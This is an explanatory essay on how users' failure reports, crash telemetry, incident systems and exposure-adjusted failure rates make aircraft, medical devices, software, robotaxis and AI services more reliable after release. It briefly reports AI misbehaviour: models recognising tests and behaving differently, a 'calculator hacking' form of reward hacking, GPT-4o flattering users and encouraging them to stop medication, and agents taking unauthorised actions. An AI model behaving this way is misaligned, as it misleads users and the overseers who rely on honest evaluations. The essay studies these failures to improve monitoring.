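# How customers' failure reports make safety-relevant technologies more reliable after release, and how far this works for AI

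## What users' failure reports add to testing before release

Companies test aircraft, cars, medical devices and software before selling them, but these products still fail in ways the tests did not reveal. Engineers call a failure that happens in real use after release a field failure. Users are usually the first to encounter one, and makers have long relied on their reports to learn what needs repair. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) are now in the same position, because their models receive requests that nobody thought of during testing, and customers often encounter the resulting mistakes before the developer does.

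### Reliability and safety

Reliability is the probability that a system does its intended job for a stated time under stated conditions. A pump that will almost certainly run for a year in fresh water may not last a month in seawater. Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm. People easily confuse the two because a more reliable machine is often safer.

A pressure tank can become more reliable without becoming safer. Leveson (2003) points out in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* that widening the margin between a tank's working pressure and its bursting pressure often brings a new danger of explosion if the tank does rupture. The textbook chapter *Safety* explains why this happens with a tank of flammable gas. Thicker walls make a burst rarer, but they also hold until the pressure is much higher, so a burst is more violent. A relief valve that lets gas out early can make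 the tank safer even if its walls are thin.

Harm can also occur when nothing has broken. Leveson describes an accident at a chemical reactor in England, where the programmers had been told to make the control computer respond to any fault by sounding an alarm and leaving all settings unchanged. A gearbox signalled low oil just after catalyst had entered the reactor, when the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water. The computer sounded the alarm and kept the flow low, so the reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air. Every component had worked as specified, so a reporting system that counted only broken parts would have missed the accident. Conversely, a product can be unreliable without hurting anyone, such as a car that won't start on cold mornings.

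Judging reliability from failure reports also requires a measure of use. Ten reports of engine trouble after a thousand flights suggest a much less reliable engine than ten after a million. Exposure is the amount of use in which failures could have occurred, such as flight hours, miles or sessions with a computer program. The failure rate is the number of failures divided by the exposure.

### Why tests miss faults

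Testing misses some faults because it differs from real use in ways that nobody thought important. Von Hippel and Tyre (1995), in *How "Learning by Doing" is Done*, studied two new machines that a computer manufacturer had built for its own circuit-board factories. After installation, users met 27 problems serious enough to merit repair, and 22 of them surprised both users and developers. One machine, which used a camera to place components on boards, worked in the laboratory but failed in the factory whenever a board was light yellow. The sample boards that the factory had sent the developers all happened to be green. The workers knew that colours varied but did not know that this would matter to the developers. The same machine also let components slide sideways on their dabs of solder paste. The developers had tested with adhesive tape because real solder would have brought the laboratory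 under the rules for hazardous materials.

Asking more questions during design would not have been enough to prevent these problems. In 15 of the 22 cases the necessary information existed while the developers were designing the machines, but in 10 of those 15 they already had it and did not see that it mattered. A circuit board has many properties, such as weight, shape and flexibility, and its colour became relevant only once the engineers had chosen a particular camera and lighting. In the other seven cases the information did not exist yet. For example, some months after the second machine went into service, other engineers thinned a plastic coating on the boards for unrelated reasons, and the machine's laser began to measure the layers underneath. No test before release could have revealed that problem. Most of the mismatches present from the start came to light within a month of installation,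 which suggests that early reports are especially worth collecting.

That study was small and took place inside one company, but *Field Testing of Software Applications* (2017) supports the same conclusion for ordinary software, using 119 bug reports. Weak testing explained only 30% of the faults, and the other 70% would have been hard to find in house. About 79% of the failures depended on something in the user's environment, most often files or the operating system. Only two of the faults were strictly impossible to test for, however, so the main obstacles were the number of combinations and the lack of information about them. The sample is also biased, because the researchers inspected more than 400 reports and could learn enough about the fault from only 119.

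Other faults escape because they are rare, and here even a perfect imitation of real use would not help much. If a fault appears with probability *p* in each session, the chance that it appears at least once in *n* sessions is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A test of 10,000 sessions has about a 10% chance (1 − 0.99999^10,000) of revealing a fault that occurs once in 100,000 sessions. If the released product is used for 10 million sessions a day, the same fault occurs about 100 times a day. A tester would need about 300,000 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and the released product reaches that number in about 43 minutes.

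For the most dangerous systems, testing would take impractically long. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A single copy would run for about 1.1 million years on average before its first failure. Testing ten thousand copies at once would still take about 114 years.

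AI developers face both difficulties. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that a typical evaluation of a language model contains hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in service process billions a day. The paper's method partly overcomes this gap. It estimates the probability of a bad answer to each query, rather than checking a single answer, and extrapolates from the worst queries in the sample to the worst in a much larger one. When 900 queries were used to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. But the method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same population, and the yellow circuit boards are a reason to doubt that assumption.

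Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, addressed that assumption at OpenAI. They took real conversations with an earlier model, removed the last answer and had the new model write its own. Language models, unlike circuit-board machines, sometimes recognise a test and behave differently in it, and this method reduced that problem too. For 20 kinds of misbehaviour across three releases, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates in real use. One forecast was too low by a factor of 21. It put the rate of "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (behaviour that earns a good score in training without doing the intended task), at 1.7 per 100,000 responses for the model GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attributed most of their large errors to differences between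 the replay and the real environment, for instance in the software tools available to the model. Testing can therefore come much closer to real use than it usually does, but this method depended on records of what earlier customers had done.

### Learning by using

The economist Nathan Rosenberg argued that some properties of complex products become known only through long use. He called this "learning by using", a phrase he made well known in his 1982 book *Inside the Black Box*. It differs from "learning by doing", in which a factory gets better at making a product.

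His main evidence came from aircraft engines. Rosenberg, Thompson and Belsley (1978), in *Technological Change and Productivity Growth in the Air Transport Industry*, followed the maintenance costs of jet engines such as the Pratt & Whitney JT3D. Costs rose in the first year, as daily service exposed unanticipated design problems. In the JT3D, parts wore out too fast because the lubricants could not withstand the heat. After the first year, costs typically fell to 30% of their initial level over a decade. Earlier piston engines had shown a similar pattern, with maintenance costs falling 80% between 1920 and 1936.

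Much of the saving came from overhauling and inspecting jets less often. The first maintenance rules for jets drew on experience with piston engines, which proved misleading because jets lasted longer. The rules required a complete overhaul after a fixed number of hours, and airlines could extend the interval only in steps of 200 hours, after tests on several engines. As experience with jets grew, airlines began to inspect engines in place, by looking inside with a borescope (a viewing tube) and analysing used oil, and took an engine apart only when they found a reason to. Some inspections of the Boeing 707 went from daily to weekly. Because engines now came in only when something was wrong, engineers could also easily identify the parts that limited engine life and concentrate on redesigning them.

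The cost figures are therefore weaker evidence about failures than they seem. Much of the fall came from airlines learning which work they could skip, rather than from improvements to the engine. Better evidence is that engine removals for maintenance and repair declined in each of the first ten years, even under the new inspection regime, before major structural parts began to reach the end of their lives. Airlines were also well equipped to learn from failures, with mechanics, logs and a strong financial interest in finding the cause of a delay, all of which most chatbot users lack.

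Aviation also had the advantage that airliner designs change slowly, so old lessons still apply. Leveson credits this for the success of what engineers call "fly-fix-fly", in which each accident leads to a change that prevents its repetition. The US Air Force's Atlas F missile, by contrast, was a new and far more complex design. Within 18 months of entering service, four of the 71 missiles blew up in their silos. The investigations uncovered so many deficiencies that the Air Force retired the whole system rather than pay to correct them.

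### From report to repair

Experience in the field improves a product only if it reaches people who can change the product. *Rosenberg's "Learning by Using" and Technology Diffusion* (Mukoyama, 2005) presents a mathematical model in which the maker learns from users and the machines improve as a result. In practice somebody has to organise that learning, and engineers do so with a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS), a procedure that the US Department of Defense introduced in 1985. An invented example with an electric kettle shows how it works.

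Suppose an electric kettle is designed to switch itself off when the water boils. Steam passes through a narrow channel to a metal strip, which bends in the heat and cuts the current. A customer writes to the company to say that the kettle kept heating until it was dry. Nothing caught fire, so this was a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. The company still records it, along with the kettle's model, production batch and age, and the town where the customer lives.

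The company sends the customer a replacement, but also asks for the old kettle back to find out why it failed. Its engineers first suspect the metal strip, but the strip works. They then find limescale blocking the steam channel. When they review earlier complaints, they notice that nearly all came from towns with hard water, whereas the laboratory had tested the kettle with purified water.

The next step is corrective action, a change meant to remove the cause of a failure and not only its symptom. The company widens the channel in new kettles. This doesn't fix the kettles it has already sold, so it has to decide whether to recall them or whether descaling instructions are enough.

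Finally, the engineers check the repair by boiling hard water in the new design a few thousand times and then tracking the number of reports per kettle in use. If that number does not fall, they reopen the case. They have to interpret it carefully, because many owners never report failures and a drop can mean only that people have stopped reporting them. Repeating this process for one fault after another should produce reliability growth, a fall in the failure rate over time as the company finds and removes causes.

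### Failure and repair in an AI system

Failure is often harder to identify in an AI model than in a kettle that boils dry, because nobody has written down exactly what the model should do. *Safety* notes that machine-learned models have no meaningful functional specification, and that for some tasks people may not even be able to say what a correct output is. Complaints partly make up for the missing specification, since they show the developer what customers thought the product was for.

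Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, define failure to include both wrong outcomes, as when Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger inaccurate information about bereavement fares, and unacceptable processes. An AI agent, meaning a model that acts through software tools, fails if it finishes its task by breaching privacy or taking an action that nobody authorised. Pan and colleagues also count a correct answer as a failure if the reasoning behind it was invalid, and count it as a success when a system lacks the information to answer and says so. This definition seems right for engineering, but it includes many failures that customers cannot report, since they usually see the answer and not the steps that led to it.

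The failure may also lie outside the model. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. As with the English reactor, no single component appears to have failed. The deployer, the company that uses the model in its own product or service, may then have to make the repair, rather than the developer that built the model.

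Chance also makes customers' reports harder to confirm. A conventional program that receives the same input in the same internal state will normally fail every time or never. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, and Jones and colleagues found many queries that produced a harmful answer less than 1% of the time. If a customer's prompt fails 1% of the time, an engineer who tries it ten times has about a 90% chance of seeing only good answers, and may wrongly dismiss the report.

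Pan and colleagues also define repair more broadly, to include retraining the model, revising the policy it should follow, and tightening the gates, which are checks that can block an action before it takes effect. Retraining may make a bad answer less likely without ruling it out, and it can change how the model handles unrelated requests. A gate limits the damage a mistake can do without changing the model, much like the relief valve on the tank. To tell whether failures have become rarer after a repair, the developer needs a record of exposure, which for AI could be miles driven, hours of work on tasks or calls to software tools. Pan and colleagues add that evidence of reliability expires when the model, its tools or the documents it consults change. An AI developer that replaces its model every few months therefore has to establish each time how much of the old record still applies, whereas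 the kettle company can keep adding to the same record for as long as it makes the same kettle.

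## Getting failures reported

The kettle company learned of its blocked steam channels because a customer wrote to it. Many owners would have thrown the kettle away without telling the company. A maker can hear about more failures in several ways. A product can automatically send its maker telemetry, which is data about its own operation, such as a crash report. Customers can press a complaint button, contact a support desk, return a broken product or claim on its warranty. Many software companies run bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. In aviation and a few other fields, people can also report in confidence to a neutral body that has no power to punish them.

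| Channel | What it catches | What it misses | Cost in privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemetry | Failures that software can detect, including ones nobody would bother to report | Wrong results that look normal | Potentially high, since the data may include whatever the user was working on |
| Complaint buttons and support tickets | Anything a customer notices and minds | Failures that customers overlook or put up with | Moderate: customers choose what to send, but may include other people's details |
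| Returns and warranty claims | Broken parts, with the part itself to examine | Failures after the warranty ends, or not worth the trouble of a return | Low for a kettle, high for a phone |
| Bug bounties | Obscure flaws, mostly in security, that take skill to find | Everyday failures that earn no reward | Usually low, since testers can use their own accounts |
| Confidential reports to a neutral body | Near misses and the reporter's own mistakes | Failures that nobody noticed | Low for the public, but serious for the reporter if a name leaks |

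### Automatic crash reports

Microsoft has collected crash reports through a system called Windows Error Reporting since 1999. *Debugging in the (Very) Large* (Glerum, Kinshumann et al., 2009) describes the system, which by then ran on about a billion computers and had collected billions of reports. Nobody could read them one by one, so the system sorts them into groups called buckets. Ideally, each bucket would hold all the reports of one bug and no others.

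The sorting starts on the user's computer. When a program crashes, Windows makes a label from the program's name and version, the component that failed, and the position of the instruction that was running. Two copies of Word that crash at the same instruction get the same label, even if their users were writing different documents. In over 90% of cases Microsoft already has enough data about that bucket, and the computer sends only the label. Otherwise Microsoft's servers request more, usually starting with a small extract of the computer's memory. An analysis program with about 500 rules then works out which component most likely caused the crash, and may move the report to a different bucket. One rule excludes certain basic functions, such as the one that copies memory, because the mistake lies in the code that called them.

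The sorting is far from perfect. In a trial of Office 2010 by 9,000 of Microsoft's own staff, up to 37% of the reports about PowerPoint may have landed in the wrong bucket, mainly because reports of one bug ended up in several. But programmers can still use rough buckets to decide where to start. Half of the reports about Excel in that trial fell into fewer than 2% of its buckets, so a few repairs could help many people. The team's motto was "data not decibels", meaning that the most common bugs should come before the ones that the loudest customers complain about.

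Large numbers of reports also help to find causes that no single report would reveal. Microsoft once received many crash reports that seemed to point to a part of Windows. But 96% of the affected computers had the same driver (the software that operates a device) from another company, far more than the driver's market share. That company looked again at its code and found the bug.

The system found bugs that other methods had missed. While developing Windows Vista, programmers fixed over 100,000 bugs with automatic analysis tools, and crash reports from trial users then led them to another 5,000. They were also 4.5 to 5.1 times as likely to fix a bug reported through the system as one reported by a person. Glerum and colleagues explain that the automatic reports record what was happening inside the program, while people can describe only the symptoms. The comparison probably overstates the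 advantage of automatic reports somewhat, since a crash is clearly a bug and many complaints from people are not about bugs.

Windows still asked for users' consent before sending anything, and the default answer was no. Users of Windows XP sent an estimated 40% to 50% of error reports. Vista let people agree once to all future reports, and the share rose to between 70% and 80%. Some users had given up on reporting because they never heard back, including a reader quoted in ITPro Today's *Windows Error Reporting* who had started clicking "Don't Send". Microsoft did try to respond, and by 2009 it could point users to a software update for 47% of crashes in the core of Windows.

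A memory extract may contain part of a private letter. Microsoft erased serial numbers, collected as little memory as it could and allowed its staff to use the data only for improving software, but it could not reliably find personal details in what remained. Employers could also switch on reporting without letting their employees refuse.

A more basic limitation is that these reports cover only events that software can detect as errors, such as a crash, a failed installation or a program that stops responding for five seconds. If a spreadsheet adds up the wrong column and displays the total as usual, Microsoft receives no report. Most mistakes by language models are like the wrong total, in that the software doesn't detect them as errors.

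### How much people leave out

When only a person can notice a failure, the maker depends on that person to report it. Under-reporting is the gap between the failures that happen and those that people report, and researchers have measured it best in medicine.

*Medical Devices* (Chelimsky, 1987) presents a study by the US General Accounting Office (GAO), which carried out investigations for Congress. The GAO asked staff at a national sample of hospitals about problems they had in 1984 with ten kinds of device, such as infusion pumps and replacement heart valves. It then traced each report from one organisation to the next until the report reached the regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), or went no further. The GAO estimated from the answers that there had been 1,175 problems nationwide. Hospitals had reported 51% of them to someone outside the hospital, manufacturers had 12%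 in their central files, and the FDA had recorded less than 1%.

Much of the information was lost after somebody had already complained. Staff made 83% of their outside reports orally, often to a sales representative, and over half of the reports meant for manufacturers went only to a regional office. When a company receives few complaints at headquarters, its customers may therefore be complaining to a sales force that doesn't pass the complaints on.

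Hospital staff were less likely to report a device problem to anyone outside the hospital if it had injured a patient. The one death in the survey went unreported. Fear of blame or a lawsuit could explain this, though Chelimsky did not test this. Staff reported problems with devices under a warranty, service contract or exchange agreement almost twice as often as problems with other devices, presumably because they could get a free repair. They were least likely to report problems they attributed to wear. Warranty claims are therefore a better guide to early failures than to how a product ages.

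These percentages do not describe all device failures, because the GAO chose devices that experts thought troublesome and asked each hospital for one significant problem. They also predate manufacturers' general duty to report serious incidents to the FDA. Reports increased once the law required them. According to GAO's *Medical Device Reporting* (1997), manufacturers sent almost four times as many in 1991–94 as in the previous four years, but the FDA did not systematically make sure that anyone dealt with the problems.

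Hospitals still report very little directly. *National adverse event reporting for medical devices in Israel, 2013–2024* puts their share of the reports in the FDA's device database at about 0.5%, with another 0.7% from people who report voluntarily. Nearly all the rest come through manufacturers, sometimes late. MedTech Dive summarised a study of about 4.4 million reports from 2019 to 2022, of which manufacturers filed 71% within the required 30 days and 13.6%, or about 600,000, late. The other 15.5% had missing or invalid dates. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* says over 1.2 million reports missed the deadline, but that total is only possible if it includes the ones without a usable date.

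Side effects of medicines are also severely under-reported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a systematic review by Hazell and colleagues that found under-reporting rates as high as 94%, judged against the reactions that closer monitoring of patients had detected. Even serious reactions often go unreported. Toxic epidermal necrolysis is a life-threatening condition in which the skin peels away. Canadian researchers counted 674 cases over six years, of which the national reporting programme had received only 4%. Yet one Australian centre reported 71.6% of its severe skin reactions. Because reporting rates vary so much, nobody can work out the true number of reactions by multiplying the number of reports by a standard factor. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* quotes a 2006 estimate that doctors and patients report only 5% to 10%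 of reactions, but treats the real extent of under-reporting as unknown.

Health workers often don't report failures even when they believe reporting helps. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* (Bhosale, Valipay and colleagues, 2026) combined 19 surveys about medical devices, all but one from India. In these surveys, 94% of staff agreed that reporting makes patients safer, but only 17% had ever reported anything. Some of the others may never have encountered a failure, but 42% of staff did not know that a national reporting programme existed, and only 19% had attended any training. *Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Ethiopia* (Hailu and Mohammed, 2020), a review of Ethiopian studies, found that about a third of health professionals did not know how to report a drug reaction. A short form that staff can find would probably achieve more than another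 campaign about the importance of reporting.

### Admitting one's own mistakes

A better reporting form will not help much if the person reporting made the mistake and could lose their licence over it. American aviation has dealt with this problem for fifty years through the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

In December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines. The crash led the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to seek reports of such near misses. But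 the FAA also punishes pilots who break the rules, so it paid NASA, which has no such power, to receive the reports instead. NASA opened the reporting system in April 1976.

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how the agency handles reports from pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. Two analysts with aviation experience read each report within five working days, and may telephone the reporter to clarify details. NASA then returns the strip at the top of the report form, which bears the reporter's name, and removes anything else that could identify the people involved. It places selected reports in a public database and destroys the originals. NASA states that the system has never revealed a reporter's identity.

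The strip is worth keeping because it proves that its owner sent a report. If the FAA later finds that a pilot broke a rule, it may record the violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if the pilot meets four conditions:

- The violation was not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of the rules in the previous five years.
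- The pilot sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when he or she should have known about it.

A separate regulation, which NASA (2016) quotes, stops the FAA from using the reports themselves to punish anyone, again with exceptions for accidents and crimes. Together, these rules give a pilot who has just made an honest mistake good reason to report it within days, and little reason not to. A pilot who has crashed gets no such protection, so the system mostly collects near misses.

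NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early days and now generally receives more than 10,000. By April 2026 the total had passed 2.3 million. NASA cannot order fixes, but it has sent over 8,150 alerts to organisations that can. A 2023 alert concerned two official charts that gave conflicting information about a holding pattern (the loop that aircraft fly while they wait to land), and the FAA arranged to correct them. NASA acknowledges that nobody can say how many accidents this has prevented. The secrecy also hinders investigators, because if a new question comes up a year later, they can no longer find the person who knows the answer.

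*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI has no widely adopted system for collecting near misses. Immunity for people who report failures would mean little to someone who uses a chatbot at home, because they have no licence to lose, but it could matter a great deal to a nurse who copied a wrong dose from a chatbot or an engineer who left a safeguard switched off.

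### Who notices failures in AI services

The best public figures on how AI failures are discovered come from Microsoft, which runs OpenAI's models for business customers. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined the company's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. An incident is any service problem for which a person or a monitoring program opened a ticket. Hundreds of thousands of these incidents concerned generative AI.

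People detected 38.3% of these incidents, and automatic monitors detected the rest. In Microsoft's other cloud services, people detected only 13.7%. "People" includes engineers as well as customers, so customers alone detected less than 38.3%. The monitors were also less accurate for AI services, where 11.0% of their alerts were false alarms, compared with 3.8% in the other services. People's reports about AI services were wrong less often than the monitors' alerts, at 6.6%, but in the other services people were wrong slightly more often than the monitors.

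Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to immaturity. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from ones designed for other kinds of software. The AI services also had less varied monitoring, with about 26 distinct monitors per 100 monitor-reported incidents, compared with 74 elsewhere. But some failures are hard for any monitor of this kind to detect. When a model produces nonsense, the service has technically worked, because it answered the request without an error. Users were often the ones to report such cases.

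Relying on people made the work slower. Engineers had to reassign 14.3% of the incidents reported by people to another team, compared with about 9% of those detected by monitors, which usually identify the service at fault. On average, AI incidents took 1.12 units of time to bring under control, compared with 0.65 for other incidents. (Microsoft did not let the researchers publish the actual hours.) Human reporting cannot explain all of this difference of about 70%, because even among incidents detected by monitors, AI incidents took longer than others.

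Bugs in the code caused 21.5% of the serious incidents, but engineers ended only 7.6% of the incidents by changing code. More often, they improvised a fix for the specific incident (22.4%) or rolled back a bad change by returning the system to an earlier version (15.2%). In another 19.7%, the service recovered without help. These figures cover only how the immediate trouble ended, and engineers may have made a proper repair later.

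The study is more informative about outages than about bad advice. In half of the serious incidents the service was slow or partly unavailable, and in another 36% engineers or customers could not get a model or its resources running. Only 14.5% involved bad output, including faults in the filters meant to block harmful content. One false answer in an otherwise normal conversation will hardly ever lead anyone to open a ticket. The data is also old for AI, and monitoring has probably improved since February 2024, but Sidhu and colleagues still cited the 38.3% in 2026 as evidence of gaps in automatic detection.

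### Channels for AI users

Users have sometimes caught a serious fault without a formal reporting channel. In April 2025 OpenAI changed GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and people began to post examples of it flattering them, endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging them to stop taking their medication. OpenAI reversed the change about a week later. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes this case but warns against relying on social media to catch faults. The GPT-4o fault affected almost everybody, and the examples were funny or alarming enough to share. Reports of a duller fault that affected only a few people would not have spread.

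They propose a more organised version called aggregated individual reporting. Anyone affected by a particular AI system could report a bad experience with it. An administrator would pool the reports over time to look for patterns, and would act when a pattern met certain conditions. They modelled this partly on the US system for reporting side effects of vaccines. One case of myocarditis (inflammation of the heart) after a vaccination is weak evidence that the vaccine caused it, but unusually frequent reports of it after COVID-19 vaccines were a reason to investigate. Similarly, a hospital could collect doctors' complaints about software that writes up their appointments, and might discover that it tends to make mistakes when a patient has to take medicine on a schedule. The hospital could then warn its doctors and tell the software's maker.

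The administrator could be the AI developer, a deployer such as the hospital, or an outside body. A developer can repair the model but may be tempted to play down complaints about it. An outside body may find it easier to win trust, as NASA did, but usually lacks the record of exposure needed to calculate a failure rate. Dai and colleagues knew of no public scheme of this kind for AI in mainstream use.

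Public databases of AI incidents consist largely of news stories about many different systems, so they seldom reveal a pattern in any one of them. Bug bounties usually deal with each flaw separately and attract people who are trying to break the system, so they are useful for finding jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) but not problems such as poor advice about pensions. Anthropic's tool Clio groups conversations, much as Microsoft groups crashes, but it is designed to show how people use the model, not what they think went wrong.

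Sidhu and colleagues reviewed what 11 leading AI developers had published about monitoring in their safety frameworks. Six clearly described channels for reporting problems: Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI. Eight described bug bounties. Anthropic, for instance, has an email address for safety problems and private bounty programmes, and Microsoft requires its product teams to collect and address user feedback. The survey covered only public documents, so a company may have a channel it didn't mention. But as the hospital surveys showed, customers can't use a channel they don't know about.

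The simplest channel is the thumbs-down button that many chatbots display under each answer. Pressing it takes almost no effort, and developers can also use the ratings as a reward signal in training. But someone who believes a false answer has no reason to press it, and the people who do press it may differ from other users in what they ask and what annoys them. A developer therefore needs to know what share of its users ever rate an answer, and who those users are, before it can conclude much from the ratings.

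To learn from a complaint, the developer also needs to see the conversation, which can conflict with users' privacy. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) favours more monitoring of how people use AI but warns that government scanning of private chats would limit political freedom. Sidhu and colleagues note that keeping less data protects users but can leave investigators without the records they need. At Anthropic, privacy controls limit when engineers may read conversations that users have not reported. Some business customers have agreements under which the developer keeps none of their prompts or the AI's answers. If one of them complains, the developer has only what the customer chooses to send, perhaps a single screenshot, and cannot search that customer's other conversations for earlier cases of the same failure.

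## Turning reports into failure rates

Imagine that an AI assistant sometimes books appointments for the wrong day. Its developer received 20 complaints about this in March. In April a newspaper wrote about the fault, and the developer received 60. The fault may have become three times as common, but it may also have stayed the same or even become rarer, because the number of reports depends on three things:

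reports = exposure × failure rate × share of failures reported

If people reported 5% of failures in March, that month's 20 reports came from 400 failures. If the article then led people to report 15%, April's 60 reports also came from 400 failures. With a million bookings in each month, the failure rate would have stayed at 400 per million. If nothing had changed between the months, each of the 80 reports would have been equally likely to arrive in either one, and a split as uneven as 60 to 20 would happen less than once in 10,000 tries. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the rise in reports, but several others remain.

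| What may have changed | Data that would show it |
|---|---|
| People used the assistant more | The number of bookings in each month |
| The assistant failed more often per booking | A check of randomly chosen bookings from both months |
| People reported a larger share of failures | The number of complaints compared with the failures found in the random check |
| Readers of the article reported old failures | The date of each failure, as well as the date of the report |
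| People reported the same failure more than once | The booking number on each report |
| Staff began to file similar complaints under this heading | A second sorting of the March complaints by the April rules |

The random check is the most useful of these because it doesn't depend on anyone deciding to complain, but the sample has to be large. At 400 failures per million bookings, a sample of 50,000 bookings from each month would contain about 20 failures, enough to notice if the rate tripled. A sample of 1,000 would probably contain none. A developer that can't run such a check should at least divide the number of reports by the exposure, though the result will still depend on how willing people were to report.

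### Choosing what to count

The right measure of exposure depends on when failures tend to happen. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that dangerous failures of flight-control computers are most likely at take-off and landing, so a rate per flight may be more sensible than a rate per hour. An airline that switched to longer flights would reduce its failures per hour without making any flight safer. Similarly, a developer whose AI agent fails mostly when using software tools would learn more from failures per tool call than from failures per conversation.

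Failures must be counted just as carefully. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis (robotaxis) in several American cities, gives the example of two cars that each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but two crashed cars, or one per 100 miles. A robotaxi company counts the crashes of its own cars, so the fair comparison is with the rate of crashed cars among human drivers. In the United States in 2022, the police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing robotaxis with the lower figure would make them look about 70% worse, relative to human drivers, than they are.

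News stories often give no exposure. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) relays a count of eight crashes in the first two months of Tesla's Cybercab service. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, explains in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that outsiders can't turn such a count into a rate because US rules require self-driving car companies to report crashes but not mileage. Only Waymo volunteers its driverless miles.

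### Self-driving tests in California

Where mileage is available, accounting for it can change both the ranking of companies and the apparent trend. Pan and colleagues reanalysed 479 disengagements that four companies reported while testing self-driving cars on public roads in California between December 2017 and November 2019. A disengagement is an exit from autonomous mode, for instance because the test driver takes over, rather than a crash. The records also include the miles driven each month.

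For each company, the model gives the expected number of disengagements in month *t* as

*x* × e^(α + β*t*)

Here *x* is the number of miles driven that month, so the rest of the formula is the rate per mile. The rate starts at e^α and is multiplied by e^β every month. It stays constant if β is zero and falls by about 5% a month if β is −0.05.

The model first assumes that actual counts scatter around the expected number in a Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen independently. Its variance equals its mean, so a month with nine expected disengagements will usually have between six and twelve. Real counts often vary more than that. To measure the variation, Pan and colleagues squared the difference between each month's actual and expected counts, then divided the square by the expected count. They added up the results and divided the total by the number of months minus two,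 because they had already used the data to estimate two quantities, α and β. The result, φ, should be about 1 if the Poisson assumption holds. If φ is higher, the estimate of β is less certain than it seems, and multiplying its standard error by √φ corrects for this. Statisticians call this a quasi-Poisson model.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | φ | Monthly change in rate | 95% range of that change |
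|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | 2.03 | −2.1% | −5% to +1% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | 1.09 | −7.0% | −9% to −5% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | 2.99 | −13.6% | −20% to −6% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | 1.12 | +0.8% | −4% to +5% |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate per mile. Zoox had about a quarter as many disengagements, and its rate per mile was seven times Waymo's.

Waymo's rate seems to have fallen by 2.1% a month, which would add up to a fall of almost 40% over two years. The estimate of β is −0.021, with a standard error of 0.016 after correcting for monthly counts that varied about twice as much as a Poisson distribution allows. The estimate is therefore only 1.3 standard errors from zero, and the data are consistent with anything from a fall of about 70% over the two years to a rise of nearly 30%. Without the correction, the standard error would be 0.011,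 and the estimate would look like weak evidence of improvement. Waymo may well have improved, but we can't establish that from these figures. Pan and colleagues recommend that a company in this position keep monitoring rather than report progress. The declines at Cruise and Pony AI are large enough to remain evidence of improvement after the correction. Zoox drove too few miles for us to conclude much from its flat trend.

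The correction allows for the extra scatter without explaining it. The scatter may arise because bad months come in clusters, or because a company changes its cars or its routes. Changes like these can also create a trend, because a company that moved its tests to quieter streets would have fewer disengagements even with the same software. The rate also depends on the test drivers. A nervous driver takes over when there is no need, and an inattentive one misses a real danger, so the rate could fall partly because the drivers have come to trust the car.

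### Robotaxi crash rates in 2026

The Californian data are now historical. Robotaxis carry passengers without a test driver, so researchers can count crashes instead of disengagements. Waymo's latest figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026.

| Crashed vehicles per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers in the same areas | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
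| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Under-reporting affects this comparison too, but here the missing reports are mostly from human drivers. Waymo therefore raised the human rate for injury crashes, using an official estimate that 32% of them are never reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. Waymo also adjusted the human rates to match the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since busy districts have more crashes.

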